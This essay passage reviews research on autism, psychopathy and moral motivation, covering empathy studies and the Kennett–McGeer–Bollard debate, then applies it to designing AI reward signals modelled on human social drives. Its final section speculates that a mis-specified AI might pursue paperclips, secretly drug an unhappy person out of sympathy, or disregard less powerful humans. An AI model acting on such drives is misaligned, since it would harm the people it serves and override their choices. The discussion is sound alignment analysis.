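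All of the boys were autistic, so autism can't explain the difference between them. Something that goes with callousness seems to have weakened the callous boys' grasp of the moral–conventional distinction, which autistic children in general can make. The sample was small and unusual, and the boys may have differed in other ways, such as their upbringing. Still, comparing autistic boys with each other is much better controlled than comparing autistic people with prisoners or website visitors.

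Studies disagree about whether autistic traits make the effects of callousness worse. Among 49 boys with behaviour disorders, aged about ten, callous traits reduced affective empathy less in those with more autistic traits. Among 134 younger children with conduct problems, those high in both callous and autistic traits had the least affective empathy. Maguire and colleagues suggest that differences in age, sex and measurement could explain the disagreement.

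### Does concern matter more than pleasure in company?

The case for concern is that autistic people get less pleasure from company but keep most of their concern for others and have fairly ordinary moral values, while psychopathic people have little concern and treat others badly. The argument would be little weaker if psychopathic people also took less pleasure in company, because the two groups would still differ in concern, and that would still better explain the difference in their values.

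The argument is reasonable, but the two changes differ greatly in size. Nero and colleagues' groups were 3.8 standard deviations apart in psychopathy, because the researchers had selected people from the extreme. Autistic and non-autistic people differ by only about 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations on most measures of social reward. Across Nero and colleagues' whole sample, psychopathy and discounting had a correlation of 0.43. If social reward were as important for generosity as psychopathy is, a group whose social reward was 0.4 standard deviations lower would be less generous by only about $0.43 \times 0.4$, or 0.17 standard deviations. None of the studies of autistic people's generosity was large enough to detect a difference that small. The British, German and Japanese results point in the opposite direction, which is some evidence that pleasure in company matters less, but comparing a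 small difference in social reward with a very large difference in psychopathy can't establish this.

Concern is also somewhat lower in autism. On questionnaires the gap is about 0.5, at least as large as most gaps in social reward. If values depended closely on concern, autistic people should say they care less about harm, but they don't. Either the questionnaires underestimate autistic people's concern, as the photographs suggest, or values can survive a moderate loss of concern, just as they seem to survive a moderate loss of pleasure in company.

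Psychopathy involves other changes too. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, boys with psychopathic tendencies reported less fear than the comparison boys, cared less about punishment and had a stronger wish to dominate. A child who isn't afraid of punishment may learn fewer rules, whatever he feels about his victims. Nero and colleagues' finding that only meanness predicts discounting makes fearlessness a less likely explanation for a lack of generosity, but not for violence or theft. Psychologists usually define meanness to include a lack of close attachments as well as a lack of empathy, so it doesn't distinguish not caring about people from not wanting them around.

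To separate the two, researchers need to measure both in the same people, along with their moral choices. None of the 36 studies in Maguire and colleagues' review both measured how rewarding participants found other people and had them make moral choices that required personal sacrifice. Among the experiments on fairness, Klapwijk and colleagues' study of boys who read happy or angry messages comes closest, because it recorded the same participants' brain responses and choices about sharing. But a boy's reaction to a peer's anger over an unfair offer is a poor measure of how much he enjoys other people's company.

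The most useful participants would be people who prefer to be alone but are upset by anyone's suffering, and people who enjoy company but don't care whom they hurt. Neither group needs a diagnosis, so researchers could find both by screening a few thousand adults, as they did with students to find the extremes of autistic and psychopathic traits. If concern matters more than enjoying company, the solitary but caring people should share money with strangers and turn down tainted money about as often as anyone else, and the sociable but callous people should do both less often.

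## Can morality rest on something other than empathy?

Philosophers have used the contrast between autism and psychopathy to revisit an old dispute about what makes people moral. Kennett (2002), in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, argued that autistic people are conscientious despite lacking empathy, so morality can rest on something else. The argument fails as it stands, because most autistic people do seem to care about others' suffering. The replies are still useful for the question of value robustness, because they identify several motives that could each lead someone to act well.

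### Feeling with others or respecting reasons

The dispute goes back to two eighteenth-century philosophers, David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume thought moral concern grows out of sympathy, by which he meant catching other people's feelings (closer to what we now call empathy). In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, he compared people's minds to "strings equally wound up", where movement in one spreads to the rest. Nobody can observe another person's feelings directly, so sympathy has to start from the causes or effects of those feelings. Hume thought that just watching someone lay out bandages and heat the irons for an operation would fill him with pity and terror. This matters for autism because a person who is bad at reading faces could still sympathise with someone after learning what had happened to them.

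We sympathise more with friends than with strangers, but we think a good deed in China is as good as the same deed next door. Hume's explanation was that people correct for distance, much as they know that a beautiful face is just as beautiful from twenty paces away. They judge from a general point of view because otherwise they would constantly contradict one another. Hume conceded that people's motives often don't follow these impartial judgments. Social discounting experiments measure much the same gap between judgment and motive.

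In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant held that morality can't rest on human feelings, because a moral law such as the one against lying applies to every rational being. His test of an action is whether you could want everyone to act on the same principle. Borrowing money on a false promise to repay it fails this test, because if everyone did it, nobody would believe such promises.

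Kant also holds that a person must do the right thing because it is right. Otherwise, their good conduct is "only contingent and precarious", because other motives sometimes produce right actions but more often produce wrong ones. In the book's best-known example, a philanthropist's help has moral worth only once his own grief has extinguished all his sympathy for others and he still helps them out of duty.

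On a simple Humean view, someone born without sympathy would have little or no moral concern, while on a simple Kantian view they could have as much as anyone if they can reason. Neither view implies that morality depends on enjoying company. A person can find parties tedious and still wince at a stranger's injury, so even a Humean could expect ordinary values from someone whose only difference was finding social contact less rewarding.

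### Kennett's argument

Kennett's argument is about moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and be responsible for one's actions.

1. Psychopathic people are amoral, and the usual explanation is that they lack empathy.
2. Autistic people also lack empathy.
3. Many autistic people are nevertheless conscientious moral agents.
4. So a lack of empathy can't explain why psychopathic people are amoral, and moral agency doesn't require empathy.

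Kennett thinks that autistic people have a "reverence for reason" that psychopathic people lack. Driver (2010) explains in *Caring and Empathy* that, on this view, autistic people can recognise that other people's interests give them reasons to act, just as their own do, even if they have great difficulty working out what those interests are. Psychopathic people often know what others want but don't treat it as a reason to act.

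The evidence is mostly personal testimony. *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency* (Bollard, 2013) examines two of the main examples. Temple Grandin, an autistic animal scientist, built a mental library of "videotapes" of how people behave and replays them to predict what someone will do. Jim Sinclair, an autistic writer, once met a person who was sobbing with grief and couldn't answer questions about what would help. Sinclair could tell the person was upset and that doing something would be better than doing nothing, but had to work out what to do, and eventually realised the person needed to be touched. Kennett interprets this as a concern to do the right thing that doesn't depend on shared feeling.

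### Which premise fails?

Bollard disputes the premise that autistic people, like psychopathic people, lack empathy. Kennett defines empathy as imagining oneself in another person's position and coming to share their feelings as a result. On that definition, anyone who is bad at the imagining must also lack the feeling. But someone who is bad at the imagining (cognitive empathy) can still have the feeling (affective empathy), because people can learn in other ways that someone is suffering.

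Bollard cites an experiment in which parents pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer while playing with their children. Autistic children were less likely than other children to notice, but when the distress was obvious enough for them to notice, they reacted and offered comfort as often as the others. Grandin seems similar. She didn't notice that the neurologist Oliver Sacks was tired and thirsty after a long journey, but was deeply affected when he told her about a man with Tourette's syndrome who had blinded himself.

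Autistic people's concern for others is somewhat lower on average, so Bollard goes a little too far in calling their affective empathy intact. But Kennett's argument requires affective empathy to be absent, and a moderate reduction falls far short of that. The argument therefore supports only a narrower conclusion, that someone can be a conscientious moral agent despite being bad at working out what others feel. This still counts against any theory that says moral agency requires skill at taking other people's perspectives.

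Group averages also can't establish whether morality requires affective empathy. A single conscientious person who had never felt anything at another's suffering would show that it doesn't, whatever other autistic people felt. Neither Grandin nor Sinclair is clearly such a person. The autistic participants with alexithymia who made ordinary judgments in Brewer and colleagues' experiment aren't clear examples either, since people who have difficulty naming their feelings can still have them.

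Kant also wrote that we have a duty to cultivate compassion, and so should visit sickrooms and debtors' prisons instead of avoiding them. He thought compassion can prompt us to act where the thought of duty might not. Bollard builds on this, without concluding that Hume was right, and argues that affective empathy helps people notice that a situation calls for moral thought. A man with excellent principles won't help his neighbour if he never notices that she is in pain.

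If empathy were valuable only as an alarm, though, another alarm would work just as well, and Grandin's videotapes might be one. Psychopathic people can often tell that someone is in pain, but the pain doesn't seem to matter to them. This suggests that feeling contributes something beyond information, which is closer to Hume's view than Bollard intends.

### A desire for order

McGeer (2008), in *Varieties of moral agency*, agrees that morality has sources other than empathy but denies that reason is enough without feeling. According to Miller's review of *Moral Psychology, Volume 3*, which contains the chapter, McGeer thinks autistic people have a strong need to impose order on their surroundings. On this account, the need leads them to look for simple principles behind whatever rules they find, and to follow those rules without much understanding of what they are for. Their reasoning then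 serves a desire for order rather than for other people's welfare, which still fits Hume's view that all practical reasoning serves some desire.

McGeer also speculates that moral agency draws on three kinds of concern: compassion for others, concern about social position and social structure, and concern about one's place in a larger "cosmic" order. People develop these concerns to different degrees, which produces different forms of moral agency. An autistic person with less compassion than most might still act well out of a concern for social or cosmic order. Psychopathic people seem to lack the concerns that guide autistic people.

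In a published reply, *Reasons, Reverence, and Value*, Kennett (2008) suggests that the concern for cosmic order might simply be the rational disposition that Kantians have in mind, the wish to understand what we do and to do what we can make sense of. According to Miller, the philosopher Heidi Maibom finds it unclear how a concern for cosmic order would lead to moral action, and thinks a concern for social structure could by itself explain autistic people's love of order.

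The disagreement between Kennett and McGeer is partly verbal. McGeer is right if wanting one's conduct to make sense counts as a desire, and Kennett is right if it counts as part of being rational. But whether any consistent set of rules, even a cruel one, would satisfy autistic people is a factual question. We would expect people who mainly want order to be content with a cruel rule as long as everyone follows it, but people who treat others' interests as reasons for action to object.

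Autistic children can usually tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention, which suggests that they want more than order. But they also judge harmless breaches of convention strictly, which suggests that a desire for order may well be an additional motive.

### Is following rules enough?

Frédérique de Vignemont and the psychologist Uta Frith also replied to McGeer. In *Autism, Morality and Empathy*, they ask whether autism really challenges Hume's view. Their version of the puzzle, which Driver and Miller both set out, consists of four claims that can't all be true:

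- Empathy is the only source of morality.
- People who have no empathy should have no morality.
- Autistic people lack empathy.
- Autistic people have a sense of morality.

Kennett and McGeer both give up the claim that empathy is the only source of morality. De Vignemont and Frith instead question whether autistic people lack empathy and whether they are moral. They point out that some autistic people may be capable of empathy, and they doubt that autistic people can tell moral rules from conventional ones. If autistic people can't, their apparent morality could be mere obedience to rules. Most of the experiments suggest that they can, so the doubt about their morality now looks weaker than the doubt about their lack of empathy.

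The philosopher Michael Slote, who bases morality on empathic caring, is more dismissive. In a passage Driver quotes, Slote says that many autistic people have a strong emotional connection with animals, so some may be capable of empathy. He also thinks the people in Kennett's examples seem to want to fit in or please others, which most of us wouldn't call moral motivation.

Driver defends a Humean view that doesn't depend on catching other people's feelings. A doctor deciding which casualties to treat first has to suppress shared distress to work. Driver argues that morality depends on caring about doing the right thing and being able to reflect on one's own reactions and correct them. Autistic people can do both, even if they have trouble finding out what others need. Driver assumes that autistic people don't catch others' emotions, which fits poorly with the high levels of distress they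 report. But this mistake barely weakens the argument, which requires only that they care.

A related question is whether a good person must respond to the particular features that make an action wrong. Autscape's *Autism and Moral Responsibility*, a set of slides from a conference run by autistic people, quotes the philosopher David Shoemaker as suggesting that autistic people may care less about others' interests than about obeying whatever rules they have been taught, and rejects this view. *Moral Appraisal for Everyone* (Field 2021) uses the example of an insult, which may be wrong because it is unkind. One person might hold back because the remark would be unkind, and another only because they know that insulting people is wrong. Field argues that theories which require people to respond to the unkindness itself can't deal satisfactorily with neuroatypical people, and offers an alternative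 that doesn't depend on which moral reasons a person responds to.

That seems reasonable for deciding whom to praise or blame, but it doesn't settle whether someone's values are robust. A person can deserve full credit for following a rule and still not know what to do in a case it doesn't cover.

### Honesty as a test of the Kantian reading

In autobiographies, some autistic people describe strong objections to deception, but even this may not show that their morality is Kantian. Kant gave no moral credit for following an inclination, so someone who tells the truth because lying feels unnatural may be no more virtuous, by his standards, than a cheerful person who enjoys being kind. A Kantian could still admire the honesty and see no reason to change it, even if it causes trouble with friends and colleagues.

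Care ethics, by contrast, starts from relationships and the needs of the people in them. If a friend has spent all day cooking a bad meal, her feelings may matter more than telling her the truth about it. On this view, it could even be right to teach autistic children when to tell a considerate lie. A strict Kantian would object that this corrupts a child who already behaves well.

Both views may be explaining a difference that is smaller than the autobiographies suggest. People usually want to look good in their memoirs, and editors may have changed the text. Blackhurst and colleagues found no reliable difference in how often autistic and non-autistic students said they lied. Some autistic people make up their own rules for meeting others' expectations, and some of these rules may cover when to lie. A person with such rules could tell the same white lies as everyone else, but for different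 reasons.

### Objections to using autistic people as a test case

Other critics object to how philosophers have used autism in these arguments. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) calls Deborah Barnbaum's view the most extreme. Barnbaum holds that autistic people wholly lack moral capacity and so fall outside the moral community. Barnbaum has also argued that people may use reproductive technology to avoid having an autistic child, so a mistake about empathy could have serious consequences. Nathan Stout makes the milder claim that autistic people struggle with the finer details of moral judgment.

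Critical Neurodiversity replies that the evidence for an empathy deficit is shaky and rests on prejudices about disability. The post also argues, much as Milton does with the double empathy problem, that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other. If moral agents must understand others to know what is good for them, non-autistic people who misread autistic people fall short too. This doesn't show that autistic people understand others well, but anyone who excludes them from the moral community for failing to do so would have to explain why the same standard doesn't exclude many non-autistic people.

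The objection also concerns who gets to describe autistic morality. In *Understanding empathy through a study of autistic life writing*, Stenning (2020) examines autistic people's own writing and criticises the use of supposed empathy deficits to suggest that autistic people aren't fully moral. In *Autism and empathy*, Fletcher-Watson and Bird blame flawed terms, measurements and theories for the belief that autistic people lack empathy, and note that researchers have no standard definition of empathy.

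Some philosophers who compare autism with psychopathy don't doubt autistic people's moral standing. *Fine Cuts of Moral Agency* accepts that many autistic people have moral understanding and that others rightly hold them accountable. Kennett also defends their standing, but by accepting the description of autism that these critics reject. Kennett's argument also applies only to autistic people described as "high-functioning", and a few articulate people such as Grandin and Sinclair can't represent even that group.

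### One act, three motives

Bollard points out that Sinclair's decision to comfort the sobbing person could have come from at least three motives. Sinclair may have wanted to do the right thing, whatever it turned out to be, or to fit in by doing what people normally do when someone cries. Or Sinclair may have felt for the person and wanted to comfort them. All three motives lead to the same act, so the act is poor evidence of which one Sinclair had.

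The motives can lead to different acts in a less familiar situation. Suppose three pupils, each with one of these motives, find a boy crying in a school corridor while others laugh and film him. The pupil who wants to fit in may laugh too, or walk past. The compassionate pupil will probably go to him, but might not if he is a bully and the pupil feels no sympathy for him. The pupil who wants to do the right thing should help even the bully, but may help badly, for example by following a rule to hug people who are crying when the boy hates being touched. Someone who had only seen these pupils comfort their friends might have thought they had the same values.

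Kant's warning about precarious good conduct applies to the pupil who wants to fit in. Compassion and rules can also fail, but in different situations. *Responsible Agency and the Importance of Moral Audience* argues that some rigidity about rules can protect autistic people when people around them apply moral rules badly. Autistic people generally want to be able to justify their actions to others, but they depend less on others' approval of particular judgments. When the whole class is being cruel, a pupil with a rule against cruelty could therefore be more likely to refuse to join in than one who wants to fit in, although a rule to obey the teacher wouldn't help if the teacher were cruel too.

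If autistic and non-autistic people behave alike, their values may not depend much on social reward, or another motive may have compensated for weaker social reward in autistic people. McGeer's account of several kinds of concern makes the second explanation plausible. Patil and colleagues' experiment with sacrificial dilemmas may show something similar, since distress and alexithymia seemed to shift autistic people's answers in opposite directions.

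A substitute for empathy may produce ordinary behaviour in familiar situations and unusual behaviour elsewhere. Most of the experiments can't detect this, because compassion, duty and a wish to fit in would all lead to the same answer, such as that punching a classmate is wrong. The private refusals of tainted money make a wish to fit in a less likely motive, but they could come from either compassion or duty.

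## What does this say about an AI given human-like drives?

Some researchers hope to make AI systems care about people by giving them reward signals modelled on human social drives. Nobody could copy those drives exactly, so it matters how inaccurate a copy can be before the resulting values go wrong. Autistic people show ordinary concern about harm, which suggests that small differences in social drives may be tolerable. This is much weaker evidence about large differences, and a designed reward signal could differ from a typical person's social drives far more than an autistic person's do.

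### The learning part and the steering part

The most detailed proposal comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), he suggested figuring out how human social instincts work so that developers could build something similar into AI.

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, starts with almost no useful knowledge and learns from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules set by the genome and provides the rewards that train the learning subsystem. An article in the magazine Asterisk compares the steering subsystem to a teacher inside the same brain as the learner. On this view, people learn to deceive each other and squirrels learn to bury nuts because their steering subsystems reward different things, although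 their learning subsystems have much the same structure.

The steering subsystem has no concepts, which makes social rewards hard to explain. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague feels ashamed, but nothing in the brainstem represents "colleague". In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes that learned predictors connect concepts to innate reactions. For example, the brainstem reacts to a skittering shape, and a predictor learns which thoughts go with that reaction, so the word "spider" can later trigger it. Similarly, innate detectors for faces and voices switch on a signal that another person is present. The brain then briefly ignores its own bodily feelings and treats any feeling that comes to mind as the other person's.

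Byrnes thinks that a "compassion / spite circuit" turns this into a reward. Leaving out most of the detail, it amounts to

$$R = F \times A \times P$$

Here $R$ is the reward, and $P$ is how pleased or displeased the other person seems. $A$ is physiological arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake, and $F$ is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. If a friend gets hurt, with $P = -1$ and the other two at 1, the reward is −1, and easing the friend's pain brings relief. Lowering $A$ to 0.7 weakens the motive to help but doesn't reverse it. Setting $F$ to −1 instead makes the reward +1, so the injury is pleasant.

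In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds.

| | The other person is thinking about you | The other person isn't thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Approval: you want them to like you | Sympathy: you want them to be happy |
| **Enemy** | Provocation: you want to pick a fight | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer |

A follow-up post, *Social drives 2* (2025), adds a separate drive to think about and interact with people. Social reward, as psychologists use the term, would then combine at least two drives, one for approval and one for company. Sympathy would be a third drive.

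A 2023 study of the mouse brain, mentioned in Asterisk, provides some indirect support for the general picture. It found a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes would expect elaborate innate instructions. But nobody has identified the neurons that would represent $F$, and Byrnes describes the specific circuits as speculative and oversimplified.

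### How the model explains autism

Byrnes suggests that many autistic people have an especially weak drive to be liked but fairly typical compassion, because their nervous systems become aroused too easily. They would react to someone talking in the next room who isn't thinking about them, and so get plenty of practice at sympathy. Eye contact would overwhelm them, so they would avoid it and miss many of the moments that teach people to enjoy approval. Someone who barely notices distant voices but does react to eye contact would develop the opposite balance.

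This fits the evidence that autistic people respond less to praise and to being watched, and that any reduction in their concern for others is smaller and less certain. It fits less well with Hedger and colleagues' finding that autistic and non-autistic viewers differed least in how much they looked at people when someone on the screen tried to engage them, though a face on a screen may be too mild to overwhelm anyone. It also doesn't describe every autistic person. In a comment on *Social drives 2*, one autistic reader reported a strong need to be liked and almost no concern for others.

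If the explanation is right, a difference in one innate setting can greatly weaken one learned motive and barely affect another, depending on which situations a person avoids. In that case, an AI's designers couldn't predict its motives just by reading its reward code.

### Copying only the good parts

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reviews ways neuroscience could make AI safer. One proposal is to infer the brain's reward functions, build the useful ones into AI, and leave out those that produce aggression, power-seeking or sycophancy. The paper illustrates the benefit with the paperclip thought experiment, in which an AI turns everything, including people, into paperclips. An AI with prosocial rewards would want to avoid causing suffering. One whose rewards fade with repetition, as food does for someone who has eaten enough, would lose interest in making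 more paperclips.

They consider three ways to find out what the brain is optimising. The first is to train artificial networks on various tasks and see which networks come to resemble the brain. So far this hasn't distinguished very well between tasks. In one study, a network trained to predict the next word and another trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting the brain responses of people listening to English podcasts. A close match therefore doesn't reveal what the brain is optimising. The second way is to work backwards from behaviour and brain activity to the rewards that would explain them. The third is to catalogue drives that evolved long ago and are shared by many animals.

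Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards behind affection, recognition and parental care are poorly understood compared with those for food. Rewards also change over a lifetime and differ between people. Mineault and colleagues want researchers to map this variation. Studies of autistic people could help, especially if they measured sympathy, approval and interest in being with others separately.

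It may also be hard to leave out the bad parts of human drives. Designers could try to make an AI kind by keeping $F$ permanently positive in Byrnes's circuit, so that it never felt spite. But the AI might then fail to recognise spite in people, because in this model the brain learns to recognise feelings in others by first having them itself. Byrnes suggests, reluctantly, that an AI might need a little spite, perhaps only during training. If so, designers can't just pick the human drives they want, and may have to copy them more completely than *NeuroAI for AI Safety* implies.

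### Competence is a different matter from values

In an exchange of online comments with Jacob Cannell, Byrnes also used autism to argue that an AI doesn't need human social drives to be capable. Byrnes maintained that the sense of fairness, guilt, pride and the desire for revenge all grow out of innate reactions. People sometimes pursue revenge even when it ruins everything else they want, so they can't want it only because they have learned that it gets them other things. In Byrnes's view, these drives would have helped our ancestors live in small groups, but an AI doesn't need them to invent a better solar cell. Byrnes added that the strength of social drives varies hugely between autistic people, sociopaths and everyone else, yet there are highly capable people in all three groups.

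This claim is about competence, so it isn't evidence that values survive changes in innate drives. Someone can be good at chemistry whatever their values are. Byrnes thinks values depend heavily on social drives, because people consult those drives when they reason about right and wrong. A clever sociopath may understand honour without caring about it. The argument is mainly a warning that someone could build a highly capable AI without human-like social drives, because intelligence doesn't require them.

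Cannell thought that the brain has fewer innate drives than Byrnes supposes, and that curiosity and a general desire to influence the future explain most human behaviour. On this view, children seek status, for example, because they learn that it gives them influence over other people. Cannell regarded values as long-term goals that people mostly learn from their culture. An AI trained on human experience would therefore end up with values within the wide human range, though not necessarily good ones. In a later post, *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes contrasts the view that the brain is a "universal learning machine" (Cannell's 2015 term) with the view that it contains separate innate systems for language, physics and social relations.

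Cannell agreed that empathy is partly innate, that a capable AI could lack it, and that developers should try to include it. Cannell also considered empathy more fragile than curiosity, and hard to get right as an AI becomes more powerful.

### What autism lends to each side

Evidence from autistic people supports the claim about competence, though their average differences in social reward are not large. A single example, such as a brilliant engineer who cares little for approval, would be enough.

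Autism is more of a problem for Byrnes when it comes to values. *Social drives 2* attributes a great deal to approval, including pride, following norms and punishing people who break them. If that is right, people who care less about approval should also care less about norms. But autistic children judge harmless breaches of convention more strictly than other children, and autistic participants turned down tainted money in private more often than non-autistic participants. Byrnes could reply that people can get the reward just by imagining that someone they admire would approve, so being alone makes little difference. Autistic people may also imagine the approval of different people. This could be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any good deed done in private could come from imagined approval.

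Cannell's account can explain the same results if autistic people learn much the same values from their culture as other people do. But psychopathic people grow up in that culture too, and many of them know its rules without caring about them, so culture alone doesn't seem to be enough. Cannell also treats empathy as partly innate, so the contrast between autism and psychopathy can't settle the dispute.

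The experiments on reputation may separate the two views better. If people wanted a good reputation only because it gave them influence, they should care about an observer's opinion mainly when the observer can do something for them. The autistic adults in Cage and colleagues' experiment behaved this way, but the non-autistic adults in Izuma and colleagues' experiment gave more even in front of someone who could do nothing for them. This suggests that non-autistic people have a separate desire for approval, as Byrnes proposes, and that autistic people have less of it. But both experiments were small, and non-autistic people may protect their reputation out of habit because doing so is usually useful.

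### Small changes and large ones

As an invented example, suppose the strength of some social drive averages 100 in non-autistic people, with a standard deviation of 20. A gap of half a standard deviation, near the top of the usual range for differences in social reward, puts the autistic average at 90. Autism therefore tests only a small change in the drive. A programmer could set the same drive to 0 or 1,000, or make it −100 by mistake. Finding ordinary human values in a group that averages 90 is some evidence that 85 would be safe, but almost no evidence about 0, 1,000 or −100.

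Autistic people keep most human drives, from hunger to attachment to their parents, so one motive can make up for weakness in another. An AI would have only the drives that its designers gave it or that it picked up in training. If it had only one prosocial drive and that drive failed, it might have no other motive to make up for the loss.

Even a drive that works may need other drives to restrain it. *Social drives 1* points out that sympathy alone would favour secretly putting antidepressants in an unhappy person's drink, and that the desire for approval usually stops people from doing such things. Autistic people don't seem to secretly drug their friends, which is some mild evidence that a weaker desire for approval needn't lead to this behaviour. But they also know it's illegal, and many would object to it on principle. An AI with strong sympathy, no desire for approval and no such principles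 would be a very different case.

Having a different body could also distort sympathy. In Byrnes's model, people assume by default that others feel what they would feel in the same situation, and they correct this assumption through experience. Autistic and non-autistic people misread each other even though they have the same kind of body and similar needs. An AI that had never been tired, hungry or afraid of dying would have far more to correct. It could get $P$ in the formula wrong, and so sincerely try to give people things they didn't want.

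Another difference is that autistic children spend years depending on stronger adults, and most grow up to live among people who can help or harm them. This matters if Byrnes is right that sympathy and the desire for approval are both weaker towards people who seem unimportant. Byrnes's nine-year-old craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared about that of a four-year-old who idolised him. A very powerful AI might come to regard everybody as the nine-year-old regarded the four-year-old, even if its drives were exact copies of a typical person's. Studying autistic people can't show whether human values would survive this, because no autistic person has had that much power over everyone else.

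Some of the differences could make an AI safer. Developers can adjust its rewards and test many versions before they release one, which nobody can do with a child. An AI's motives may also not need to be very human. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that strange motives make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new situation, but describes current systems' success in such situations as somewhat reassuring.

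The comparison also matters less for large language models than for AI that learns mainly from rewards. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes says that language models behave somewhat as if they wanted approval, because they learn partly by imitating people. Researchers disagree about whether this behaviour will last as the models become more powerful. Their training is closer to Cannell's picture of values absorbed from human culture than to a copy of the brain's rewards, so studies of altered innate drives have little direct bearing on them. Byrnes didn't expect language models to lead to human-level general intelligence, and was more concerned about future systems that learn mainly from rewards. Those systems would have no desire for approval unless programmers added one, which nobody yet knows how to do.

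Simulations of such systems could test far larger changes in drives than any group of people provides. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's toy world already has a caregiver and a second player who needs help. Researchers could give many copies of the learner separate rewards for sympathy and approval, then weaken, remove or reverse each reward. They could also make some learners much more powerful than the other player and see whether they still clear the boulder out of the way.
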